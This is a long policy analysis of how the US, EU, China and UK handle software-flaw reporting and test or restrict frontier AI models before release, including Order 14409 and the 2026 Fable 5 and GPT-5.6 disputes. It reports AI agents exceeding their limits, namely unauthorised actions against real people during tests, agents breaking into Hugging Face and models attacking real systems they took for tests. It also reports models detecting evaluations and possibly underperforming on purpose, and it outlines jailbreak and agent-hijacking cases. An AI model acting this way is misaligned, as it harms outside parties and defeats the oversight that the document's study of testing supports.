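China's rule, the Provisions on the Management of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products, has been in force since 1 September 2021. Under Article 7, a maker must report a flaw in its product to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, whether or not anyone has exploited it. Under Article 9, researchers generally may not publish a flaw before the maker has a remedy, and they may not give unpublished details to anyone abroad except the product's maker.

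| | EU | China | US clearinghouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws covered | Those that attackers are exploiting | Any security flaw the maker learns of in its product | Those that participants choose to share |
| First report | Within 24 hours | Within 2 days | No deadline |
| Later reports | Within 72 hours, then within 14 days of a fix or other measure | No fixed deadline | No deadline |
| Recipient | National response team and ENISA | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | CERT/CC's platform, VINCE |

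AI widens the difference between these rules. Suppose a company that sells in both markets runs a model over its own code and finds 200 new flaws in a day. It would have to report all 200 to the Chinese ministry within two days, but would have to tell the EU only about flaws it knew someone was already exploiting.

The Chinese ministry has shown that it expects companies to tell it about vulnerabilities early. In December 2021, according to Chinese press reports, it suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly told it about a severe flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of open-source software. An Alibaba engineer had found the flaw and reported it to Log4j's maintainers at the Apache Software Foundation, as coordinated disclosure ordinarily calls for.

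### The danger of a central store

A government that collects reports of unfixed flaws creates a target for hackers. Moussouris asked why a hacker would attack more than a thousand software projects separately when one database held the flaws of all of them. When Gold Eagle launched, the administration had not said how it would protect sensitive data.

Supporters of central reporting can point out that every large software maker already keeps a list of its own unfixed flaws, and that hackers got into Microsoft's in 2013, as Reuters reported four years later. But a national store combines many such lists, and collecting less information is a better answer to the risk of theft. The EU receives reports only of flaws that at least one attacker already knows, and the early warning need not explain how the attack works. In exceptional cases, the national team that receives a report can also delay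 passing it on. China's ministry receives reports of flaws that may be unknown to any attacker, which are far more useful to a thief.

Governments may also want to use the flaws themselves. The NSA kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows secret for years and built a hacking tool around it. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April 2017, and a month later the WannaCry attack used it to disable computers around the world, including in British hospitals. Microsoft had issued a patch in March, but many organisations had not installed it, so both the NSA's secrecy and slow patching contributed to the damage.

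This worry applies to China's rule, which requires the ministry's platform to pass reports to a police-run cybersecurity centre and the national computer emergency team. In *Sleight of Hand*, an Atlantic Council study, Cary and Del Rosso (2023) found that the reports also reach the Ministry of State Security, an intelligence service that conducts hacking operations. It is harder to prove that a particular attack began with one of these reports. In October 2023, dozens of security experts raised a similar concern about the EU's proposal and asked legislators to bar governments from using the reports for intelligence or surveillance.

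Under a charter published in 2017, a board from several US agencies decides whether to disclose a newly discovered flaw by weighing its intelligence value against the danger of leaving it unfixed. The board meets in secret, however, and can choose not to disclose a flaw. A company that reports a flaw to get it repaired might reasonably want a stronger assurance, such as a ban on the government using any flaw it receives through the clearinghouse. Section 2(d) contains no such ban, and it gives the NSA a role in forming the clearinghouse. Participation is voluntary, so a company that distrusts this arrangement can report a flaw only to the software's maker.

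## How governments test models before release

In pre-release testing, a government body looks for dangers in a model before the public can use it, rather than waiting for someone else to report an incident or vulnerability. British and American testers need developers' consent. The EU and China require companies to assess their own models, and officials mainly check the results.

### What a tester needs

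A tester can learn a good deal through the same programming interface that customers use, but the customer version has safeguards that hide what the model can do. If the model refuses to write a hacking tool, the tester does not learn whether it could write one, and a criminal who found a jailbreak or stole the weights might still get the tool. Testers therefore often want a second version with the safeguards reduced or removed. Developers "frequently" supply one to the American testing centre, according to NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Testers may also ask to read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, because it can show why the model made a choice.

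Testers need time because a poor score may mean only that they gave the model the wrong tools or too little computing power. They also have to repeat each test, since a model's output is partly random, and read through what the model did. The EU's Code of Practice suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations.

The work also requires people who understand both AI and the relevant field, such as hacking or virology, and some of them need security clearances. CAISI, the American centre, has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. CAISI can draw on experts from other agencies through the TRAINS Taskforce.

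### What testers measure and hand back

Government testers mostly try to answer three questions, which call for different versions of the model.

| Question | Typical test | Version tested |
|---|---|---|
| What could the model do for someone who wanted to cause harm? | Hacking exercises, or questions about laboratory work with dangerous microbes | Safeguards reduced or removed |
| How well do the safeguards hold? | Experts spend days trying to get round them | The version the developer plans to release |
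| Does the model misbehave when nobody asks it to? | Long tasks that give it a chance to cheat, deceive or escape its controls | The planned version, ideally with its reasoning visible |

Governments usually give the developer private findings and suggestions rather than certifying that the model is safe. In September 2025, NIST (2025) announced that OpenAI and Anthropic had improved their security after joint work by the American centre and the UK AISI. OpenAI's account describes two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. An attacker who combined them with a trick for hijacking the agent could take over the session and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

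The American testers had studied the agent before its launch but found the flaws in the released product. Early access let them start learning about the agent sooner, but the flaws would have remained if a rule had required testing to end on launch day.

### A British test of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 the UK AISI published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Anthropic had announced the model on 7 April but offered it only to selected organisations.

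The institute gave Mythos Preview two kinds of test. One was "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a small system and find a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level exercises, which no model could solve before April 2025.

These exercises test one skill at a time, whereas a real attacker has to combine many. The institute therefore built a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". Attacking it takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control, and the institute estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. It gave Mythos Preview ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens (pieces of text) per attempt. The model completed the whole attack three times and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

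The attempts varied widely around this average. Three complete attacks account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps, so the seven failed attempts must have stopped after about 18 steps on average. Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, since three successes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But the model could sometimes complete the attack, which matters more to a defender than the exact rate because an attacker can keep trying.

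The simulated network had no staff defending it, and Mythos Preview was not penalised for setting off alarms, so the institute could not tell whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company. The model failed to complete a second simulation, of an industrial plant. These results could justify warning companies with weak defences, but they were not enough to decide whether Anthropic should release the model.

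A more realistic test can endanger outsiders, as happened in July when the institute tested models with internet access. Mythos 5 took 17 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, according to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. The institute described the 19 actions as a few connected behaviours rather than separate incidents. It is now adding network controls and monitoring its tests in real time.

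### Section 3 of Order 14409, step by step

The UK AISI chooses its own tests and can publish the results. Trump's order of 2 June 2026 calls for a more secretive process for models with strong hacking abilities. The text in the Federal Register gives the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to design it, in consultation with the White House and the Commerce Department.

1. **Benchmarks.** Officials develop classified tests of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". They share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".
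2. **Threshold.** They set the level of ability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. **Decision.** A developer can ask whether a model still under development qualifies. The NSA director decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.
4. **Access.** The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. The agreed terms must protect confidential information and intellectual property and guard against cyberattacks and insiders.
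5. **Limited release.** Trusted partners, whom the developer and the government select together, get the model before everyone else.

The order is less clear about the third step. Section 3(a) directs officials to determine the threshold, then assigns "such a determination" to the NSA director. Taken literally, the phrase covers the threshold but not the decision on each model. Most commentators assume it covers both, and the process would hardly work otherwise.

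The order's 30-day period ends when the developer plans to release the model to trusted partners, although press accounts often describe it as a period before public release. The public could therefore wait longer than 30 days. The period is also a maximum, so a developer could offer a week and still follow the order, which creates no mandatory licence.

To decide whether a model is covered, the NSA has to test it or rely on the developer's results. But the order provides for formal access only once a model is covered. It does not specify whether any earlier testing counts towards the 30 days.

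### From 90 days to 30

An earlier draft of the executive order called for 90 days. Trump planned to sign it on 21 May but rejected it after speaking to David Sacks, his former AI adviser, according to Politico reporting summarised in LaCasse's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI, cybersecurity*. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported that industry had complained of overregulation.

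The administration was divided. Sacks favoured light regulation. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted tighter restrictions because foreign adversaries might turn models such as Mythos into weapons. White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted companies to voluntarily give the government early access to their models, and the signed order largely follows their approach. Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the order.

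With a 90-day review window, a developer that releases a model every three months would always have one waiting. A 30-day window makes companies more likely to take part, which matters in a voluntary scheme. But it contains only about 21 working days, close to the minimum that the EU's Code suggests for a single evaluation. Testers can run several evaluations at once, but they would have little time to investigate a surprising result or check a fix. The Congressional Research Service warned in July that the review might be too short to identify some risks.

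### The framework that the White House did not publish

The White House announced on 3 August that it had completed the voluntary framework on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, officials went through the finished text with more than ten companies, including those three, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The officials did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so companies later had to rely largely on memory.

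What outsiders know comes mainly from unnamed people at or near these meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), published on 4 August:

- a covered model is closed, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, but the text does not clearly define the last two conditions;
- during the review, the developer's employees would have limited access to the model;
- the model would stay in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who used it;
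- officials from several agencies would carry out the review, with no single office in charge.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release. An early version may differ too much from the one customers will use. Testing a nearly finished model gives more accurate results but leaves less time to fix any problems the testers find.

If the reports are right, the limit on employees' access would go further than the order's text. Developers often use new models internally for months before releasing them. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during internal testing, so restricting staff use could reduce a real danger. But it would also stop the developer's engineers from doing much of their safety work during those weeks.

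The framework excludes open-weight models, although officials told companies that they might include them later (Mitchell 2026, *SCOOP*). The exclusion is odd, because testing before release is most useful when nobody can withdraw the model afterwards. Nolan also points out that the exclusion covers the open Chinese models that worry Washington most. A voluntary American scheme could hardly compel Chinese developers to take part, but that is no reason to exclude open models from American companies. Some smaller developers fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

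Five weeks later, a second Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported that companies still did not know how to start a review, who would carry it out or how to recognise a covered model. One source summarised the definition of a covered model as "you know what I mean". CBS News (2026) reported that the White House had not published the framework by 10 September.

### The case for secrecy and the case for publication

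The administration has barely explained its decision. An official told Axios that the government does not have to broadcast something just because it is unclassified. The White House did not respond when Semafor asked for its reasons.

Keeping the benchmarks classified is easier to justify. If a developer obtained the test questions, it could train a model on them, and the score would no longer measure the model's ability. A foreign intelligence service that obtained the questions could learn which attacks American testers worry about and which they have overlooked. Developers will also share more about an unreleased model if they trust officials to keep the information from competitors.

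The government can keep sensitive details secret and still explain how the review works. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that technical findings may need to stay classified, but argues that officials should publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review, the time limits for reviews, the number of models reviewed and the results. Export controls provide a precedent. For decades, the United States has published the encryption strength or computing performance at which its rules apply while keeping its assessment methods secret.

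If an exact threshold were published, a developer could aim just below it. De Mooy concedes this about thresholds based on computing power. Publishing only the category, such as "can break into a corporate network without help", would reveal less, and most companies would still know whether to expect a review.

Secrecy also works against the scheme's purpose, because a company that has never seen the terms has little reason to volunteer a valuable unreleased model. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had largely left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview. Five Democratic senators had already asked for the standards officials use to evaluate models, according to a report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai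 (高, 2026, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*).

The argument for secrecy therefore supports keeping the benchmarks classified but not keeping the procedure unpublished. If some paragraphs of the framework would help an attacker, officials could remove them and publish the rest.

### CAISSI and its independence

The American testing centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed its first agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. Each agreement gave it access to the company's major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The centre planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

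The institute became CAISI in June 2025. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission, in a statement by MacKenzie in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directions and the administration's AI plan. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased leading models. The new agreements allow testing in classified facilities and let experts from across government take part.

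Days after Trump signed Order 14409, the administration reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its assessments, De Mooy writes. By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped. The centre had also lost two directors since April, one of them fired within days of being hired, and the head of NIST became its acting director. In September it took its present name, CAISSI.

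White House involvement grew over the same months. A report relayed by Reuters about three senior officials' planned move to the White House said that, in about April, Lutnick had invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science policy chief, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, to help manage the centre. In November, an Associated Press report carried by ABC News cited two anonymous former officials who said the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre.

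Critics worry that political staff could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think a small, poorly funded centre would gain money and influence from being closer to the president. The centre was never fully independent, since it belongs to a department whose secretary answers to the president. But informal reporting makes it harder for Congress to find out who saw a result and who decided what to do with it, especially now that the centre has stopped publishing.

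If a statute established the centre, a president could not abolish it by order, though Congress would still have to fund it. Draft legislation that House Science Committee Republicans (2026) published in June would require Commerce to establish a testing centre at NIST within 60 days of enactment. To protect the centre's findings, the law would also need to require the centre to publish them or at least send them to Congress.

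### The EU's model report

The EU relies more on information from developers than on government tests. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the AI Act's computing threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. Developers plan their computing in advance, so they can often notify the Commission before training ends.

Companies that have signed the Code of Practice then prepare a Safety and Security Model Report for the AI Office. The report describes the model, explains why the company considers the remaining risks acceptable, and sets out the conditions under which that reasoning would fail. It also includes any reports by outside evaluators and the company's test results, with at least five examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These examples are chosen at random, which makes it harder for the company to show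 officials only flattering ones.

The company must normally give the AI Office this report by the time it puts the model on the market, but it does not have to wait for approval. If it acts in good faith and sends an interim version, it can submit the full report up to 15 working days late, so customers may have used the model for three weeks before the full report arrives. The AI Office can test a model itself if the documents are not enough, but it does not routinely do so before release.

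This approach covers more dangers than Order 14409, because signatories must consider biological and chemical weapons, loss of control and large-scale manipulation as well as hacking. Its main weakness is that the company designs most of the tests and interprets the results. British testers can find problems the developer did not think to look for, but an official reading a model report has to notice that they are missing from it.

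### China's assessment and filing

China requires providers to assess any generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, and to file it with the authorities, before offering it to the public. The provider tests the service itself or hires someone else to test it, then submits the results to the provincial internet office. That office can run its own checks before passing the file to the national Cyberspace Administration. In practice, companies do not launch the service until the filing has succeeded.

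The 2024 technical document *Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service* describes the test in detail. It lists 31 risks, including political content that the authorities prohibit, discrimination and infringement of others' rights. The company compiles at least 2,000 test questions covering all of them. It also keeps one set of questions the service should refuse and another it should answer. The service must refuse at least 285 of 300 questions sampled from the first set and no more than 15 of 300 sampled from the second. The second limit discourages companies from passing the test with a service that refuses nearly everything. A national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025.

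These numbers are public, unlike the American threshold, so a company can tell in advance whether it is likely to pass. But they mostly measure the content of a service's answers. A model that could break into a corporate network might pass if it answered political questions correctly. The rules also do not apply to models that a company uses only internally.

### What a test before release can miss

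A model may behave better when it detects that it is being tested. Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which (*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, 2025). On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Newer models are much more capable, so testers can no longer assume that a model will mistake an artificial task for a real one.

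A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. In the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026, Claude models attacked real systems while dismissing evidence that the systems were real. A model that takes everything for a test could therefore look worse in an evaluation than it would in ordinary use, or behave recklessly in ordinary use. This problem affects tests of ability less, because a model can't break into a simulated network without the necessary skill. But a model could deliberately do badly, so a low score is weaker evidence than a high one.

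Tests before release can miss rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous in one task out of 10,000, testers who run 1,000 tasks have only about a 10% chance of seeing it. If customers then give the model a million tasks a day, it will happen about 100 times a day. More time for testing helps, but no government can match the variety of real use, so officials also need evidence from after release.

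**Dangers other than hacking.** Order 14409 defines covered models by their cyber capabilities, so it would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but gave expert help with a pathogen. CAISSI can test for biological and chemical risks under its own agreements with developers, but the order's 30-day access would not apply to that model. The unpublished framework may be broader, since its reported definition refers to national security risks in general.

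Most evaluations test one model at a time. The agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated by exchanging messages, which a test of a single agent would not have revealed. De Mooy argues that reviews should eventually cover whole systems, including the tools and data that agents can reach.

**Models that nobody plans to release.** OpenAI never intended to sell the research model behind most of that attack, so a review that begins when a company prepares a release would not have started. Governments could instead test models at a certain stage of training or when the company first uses them internally, but they would then have to examine many models that never reach a customer.

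The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the order for letting the NSA director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. If the benchmark is badly designed, nobody outside the process has the access needed to notice. The NSA also uses software flaws to gather intelligence, so it may value a model's hacking ability for that purpose.

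The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards. These centres have secure buildings and staff with security clearances, and they don't depend on funding from the developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The extra step would take time, which is scarce in a 30-day review, but the centres could check the benchmark before any developer submits a model.

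These centres would be more independent of the industry than of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, funds much of their work and would choose which of them to use. They could catch technical mistakes, but they might be reluctant to accuse the department of distorting a result. Giving their findings to the congressional intelligence committees, which can already see classified material, would provide a check that the department does not control.

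## Who decides whether a model is released

In the United States and Europe, the developer normally decides whether to release a model. In China, a developer cannot in practice launch a public service until officials have accepted its filing.

### Five arrangements

The table runs from the least government power to the most.

| Arrangement | The developer's position before release | Closest example |
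|---|---|---|
| The company decides by its own safety framework | It sets its own limits and judges whether a model is within them. | The British paper of 2023 |
| The company decides but must publish its reasons | It may release a model it considers risky, but the public can read its assessment. | California's SB 53 |
| Officials advise | It shows officials the model and may ignore what they recommend. | Order 14409, as written |
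| Officials can halt or withdraw a model | It needs no permission, but a regulator can take the model off the market. | The EU AI Act |
| Nothing is released without approval | It must wait for officials to agree. | China, for services offered to the public |

Some of the British paper's suggestions belong to the next two arrangements, but a company could decline all of them, so it still decided whether to release its model.

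SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments by the time it releases a new frontier model. An honest report that the risk is high does not block the release. But the state can fine a company that breaks its own safety framework, so a written promise to hold back a dangerous model has some legal force, at least until the company rewrites the promise and publishes its reasons.

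The European Commission does not approve models in advance. Since August 2026 it has been able to require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model and, if the provider refuses, to fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

China's filing process lets officials veto both a service's launch and the content it may produce. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, cites this as a warning to US policymakers. The rules do not cover models that Chinese companies offer only abroad.

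### The release bans that California and New York gave up

Two American states came close to forbidding dangerous releases by law. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a covered model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that caused at least $500 million in damage. It would also have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely.

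Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of where a model would be used. SB 53, which he signed a year later, requires developers to publish safety information but does not ban any releases.

New York's RAISE Act contained a similar ban when the legislature passed it in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul and the legislature's leaders then agreed to rewrite much of the text to follow California's approach, and the revised version does not include the ban.

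Neither ban would have required a company to get permission before releasing a model. The company would have judged the risk first, and the attorney general would have had to convince a court that the company had judged badly. Companies complained that they could not know beforehand what "unreasonable" meant. Courts apply the same word to car makers and surgeons, but they have a century of those cases to draw on and none about frontier models. The bans would have given a company's lawyers a reason to object before a launch, while SB 53 gives them a reason to check that the paperwork is accurate.

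### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. US officials, the UK AISI and private testers helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

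An official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 pm Washington time, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Lutnick barring foreigners from both models without a licence. Anthropic then withdrew the models for everyone.

The official gave two reasons: another company's claim to have jailbroken Mythos had raised national security concerns, and the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within weeks. The risk intelligence firm RANE (2026) reported that the White House was worried about China's access in particular.

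These grounds call for different remedies. A developer can repair a safeguard, but it can do little about the state of the government's computers.

Anthropic disputed the evidence in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It said that the letter gave no details of the concern and that officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. According to the company, the jailbreak amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

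Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later described the report by Amazon researchers that had alarmed officials. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic gave other models the same tasks. Less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same flaws. All eight models that Anthropic tested on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write it.

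Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a stake in the outcome. If the results are right, the Amazon report did not show that Fable 5 had given anyone a new means of attack. But officials could reasonably have worried about the next jailbreak, because Anthropic expects someone to eventually find one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

### How the controls ended

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a selected group of American companies and federal agencies, which numbered more than 100 according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

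By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

- to give officials earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards;
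- to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and misuse, and to take part in the vulnerability clearinghouse;
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research;
- to help develop a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that Commerce dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to four security commitments. Anthropic described them as a mix of existing work and new proposals. Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests. None of the commitments gives officials a formal right to refuse a future release.

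When the controls ended, only a set of American organisations had regained access to Mythos 5, and Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on extending access to its other partners in the United States and abroad. Anthropic had always planned to restrict this version, but officials now had a say in who received it, even though the law no longer required a licence.

### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

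OpenAI planned an open launch of GPT-5.6 in late June. The White House offices of the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser asked it to start with a small group of approved partners instead. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

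The preview began on 26 June with about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Accounts of the government's role in choosing them differ slightly. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says only that the company had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. Sam Altman wrote in a memo to staff, reported by Quartz (2026), that the government was approving access customer by customer. According to OpenAI's description in Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026), the company sent names and officials gave feedback, which is consistent with both accounts.

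OpenAI's own safety framework would have allowed a wider release, because the company had concluded that Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, did not cross the framework's "Critical" threshold for hacking. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not assemble a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI acknowledged that such tests cannot capture every way of using a model, and gave this as a reason for a phased release. But the company replaced the open launch with a preview for 20 companies because the government requested it.

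OpenAI complied but said that government control of access should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems. Altman had no objection to extensive safety testing, but he wrote, "I just don’t like the idea of the government picking the customers," according to teiss.

CAISI ran further tests while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had approved the release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI made the model generally available on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. A White House official rejected the source's description, saying, "No such permission is required or granted." The official said that the companies alone decide the timing and scope of releases.

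Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI opened its leading model, Grok 4.5, to the public in the same week (Cyprus Mail, 2026). Officials had published no criteria, so outsiders could not tell whether the two models had been held to the same standard.

### Releases after July

Much less is public about later releases. Around the end of July, Altman previewed OpenAI's next family of models to senior officials, members of Congress and economists, according to an article posted by the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu. Days later, the White House showed companies its voluntary review framework, which it has not made public. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unknown which models the framework covered and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

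A company could therefore have delayed a launch or changed its list of customers at officials' request without anyone outside learning of it. The government may also have rarely intervened since July. The lack of another public dispute is consistent with both explanations.

### Whether this is licensing

A licensing system usually forbids an activity without official permission and punishes those who proceed without it. The June letter to Anthropic fits this description. It covered only foreigners' access, but in practice it blocked everyone's. The GPT-5.6 case is harder to classify, because no law required OpenAI to ask permission and there was no stated penalty for refusing.

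Section 3(c) of Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, provides that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This seems at first to rule out licensing, and in July the White House official cited the order as barring any such requirement.

The text in the Federal Register is narrower than that. Section 3(c) denies officials a new power under section 3, but does not forbid them to use their powers under other laws. Section 5 expressly preserves those powers, including Commerce's authority over exports, and provides that nobody can enforce the order in court. Commerce could therefore require Anthropic to get a licence ten days later without contradicting the order, and Anthropic could not have sued for a breach of section 3(c).

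In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, Adam Conner argues that the system is voluntary in name only. He concedes that no single step created a licensing system, but says every request to a developer since the June letter has carried an implicit threat.

Conner works for a liberal think tank that opposes Trump, but people on the right have reached the same conclusion. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, called the arrangement an informal licensing regime without consistent rules. *What Should Be Done* (2026), which the Foundation for American Innovation, a centre-right think tank, published on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, added that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to qualify.

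The best evidence for Conner's view is the official's account to Axios, in which officials asked Anthropic to pause, Anthropic did not, and the letter followed. An OpenAI executive who read that story had good reason to treat the next request as more than advice.

However, the letter responded to a specific report of a jailbreak and came before the voluntary framework existed, so Anthropic was not being punished for staying out of it. OpenAI also had its own reason to cooperate, because it believed this was the quickest way to a broad release.

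The United States is best described as having had a real licence requirement for 18 days, followed by an informal approval process that companies had reason to fear refusing. Whether that process still exists depends on what would happen to a company that refused to take part. No developer is publicly known to have refused since June.

### The administration's reasons and Anthropic's alternative

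The administration says it opposes heavy regulation and is responding to a new danger. Order 14409 credits America's lead in AI to its refusal to burden the industry, but says advanced models raise "new national security considerations". An official told Axios that Trump did not want to hurt the industry. David Sacks, who helped keep licensing out of the order, feared that the largest developers would capture a formal system and use it against smaller rivals.

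Sacks also blamed Anthropic for the scrutiny. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to Washington in April and in effect announced that he had built a cyber weapon. This criticism is partly fair, because a company that warns officials about its own product should expect them to act. But if warnings lead to sudden bans, the next company may not warn officials.

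After the controls ended, Anthropic again called for a transparent process set out in law, this time with rules that apply equally to all frontier developers. It does not claim that developers alone should decide whether to release a model.

This would suit Anthropic commercially, because predictable rules are easier to plan for and a large company can afford to comply with them. But a regulator with proper authority could also stop one of its launches for much longer than 18 days.

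### The legal basis

Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing system by executive order without authority from an existing or new statute, and that courts would quickly have stopped a scheme with no plausible statutory basis. In June, Commerce relied on an existing statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

That law suits an emergency better than a permanent system. Its regulations let Commerce impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without first publishing a rule. Congress also exempted these decisions from the usual process for court review of federal agencies, so a company has fewer grounds to challenge them. It can still argue that Commerce exceeded its authority under the statute or violated the Constitution.

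There are good arguments that Commerce exceeded its authority. The department had previously treated remote use of software as something other than an export. Congress also declared in the 2018 Act that one-sided controls are generally less effective when foreign suppliers widely offer the same item, and Anthropic found that a Chinese model could reproduce the results in Amazon's report. A court might defer to the government on national security, but it might also ask whether Congress meant an export law to govern what Americans can use at home.

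Export law does not fit every dangerous model either, because it controls only what reaches foreigners. If the developer could have reliably verified nationality, the June letter would have left Fable 5 available to every American, including those who intended to use it for crime.

A developer could argue that requiring approval before a model's release violates its right to free speech. The approval rule would be a prior restraint, meaning a government ban on speech before it is published, and American courts rarely allow prior restraints. Researchers used this argument in the 1990s against export licences for encryption software. A federal appeals panel agreed with one of them, Daniel Bernstein, in 1999, but the court withdrew the decision for a rehearing that never produced a ruling. Another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code.

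Model weights have a weaker claim to free-speech protection than source code, because programmers read code to exchange ideas and nobody reads billions of weights that way. Selling online access to a model is even less like publishing an idea. A rule that targets a model's hacking ability, regardless of the opinions the model expresses, would probably have a reasonable chance of surviving a court challenge.

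The danger is greater if officials use their approval to influence what a model says. The James Madison Institute argues that a government able to block a developer's revenue can extract concessions, which may start as safety measures and become limits on speech. Conner has a similar fear and cites Trump's earlier order against "woke AI". In 2024 the Supreme Court held unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech on their behalf. But a company would need to prove the coercion, which is difficult when officials make their requests in private.

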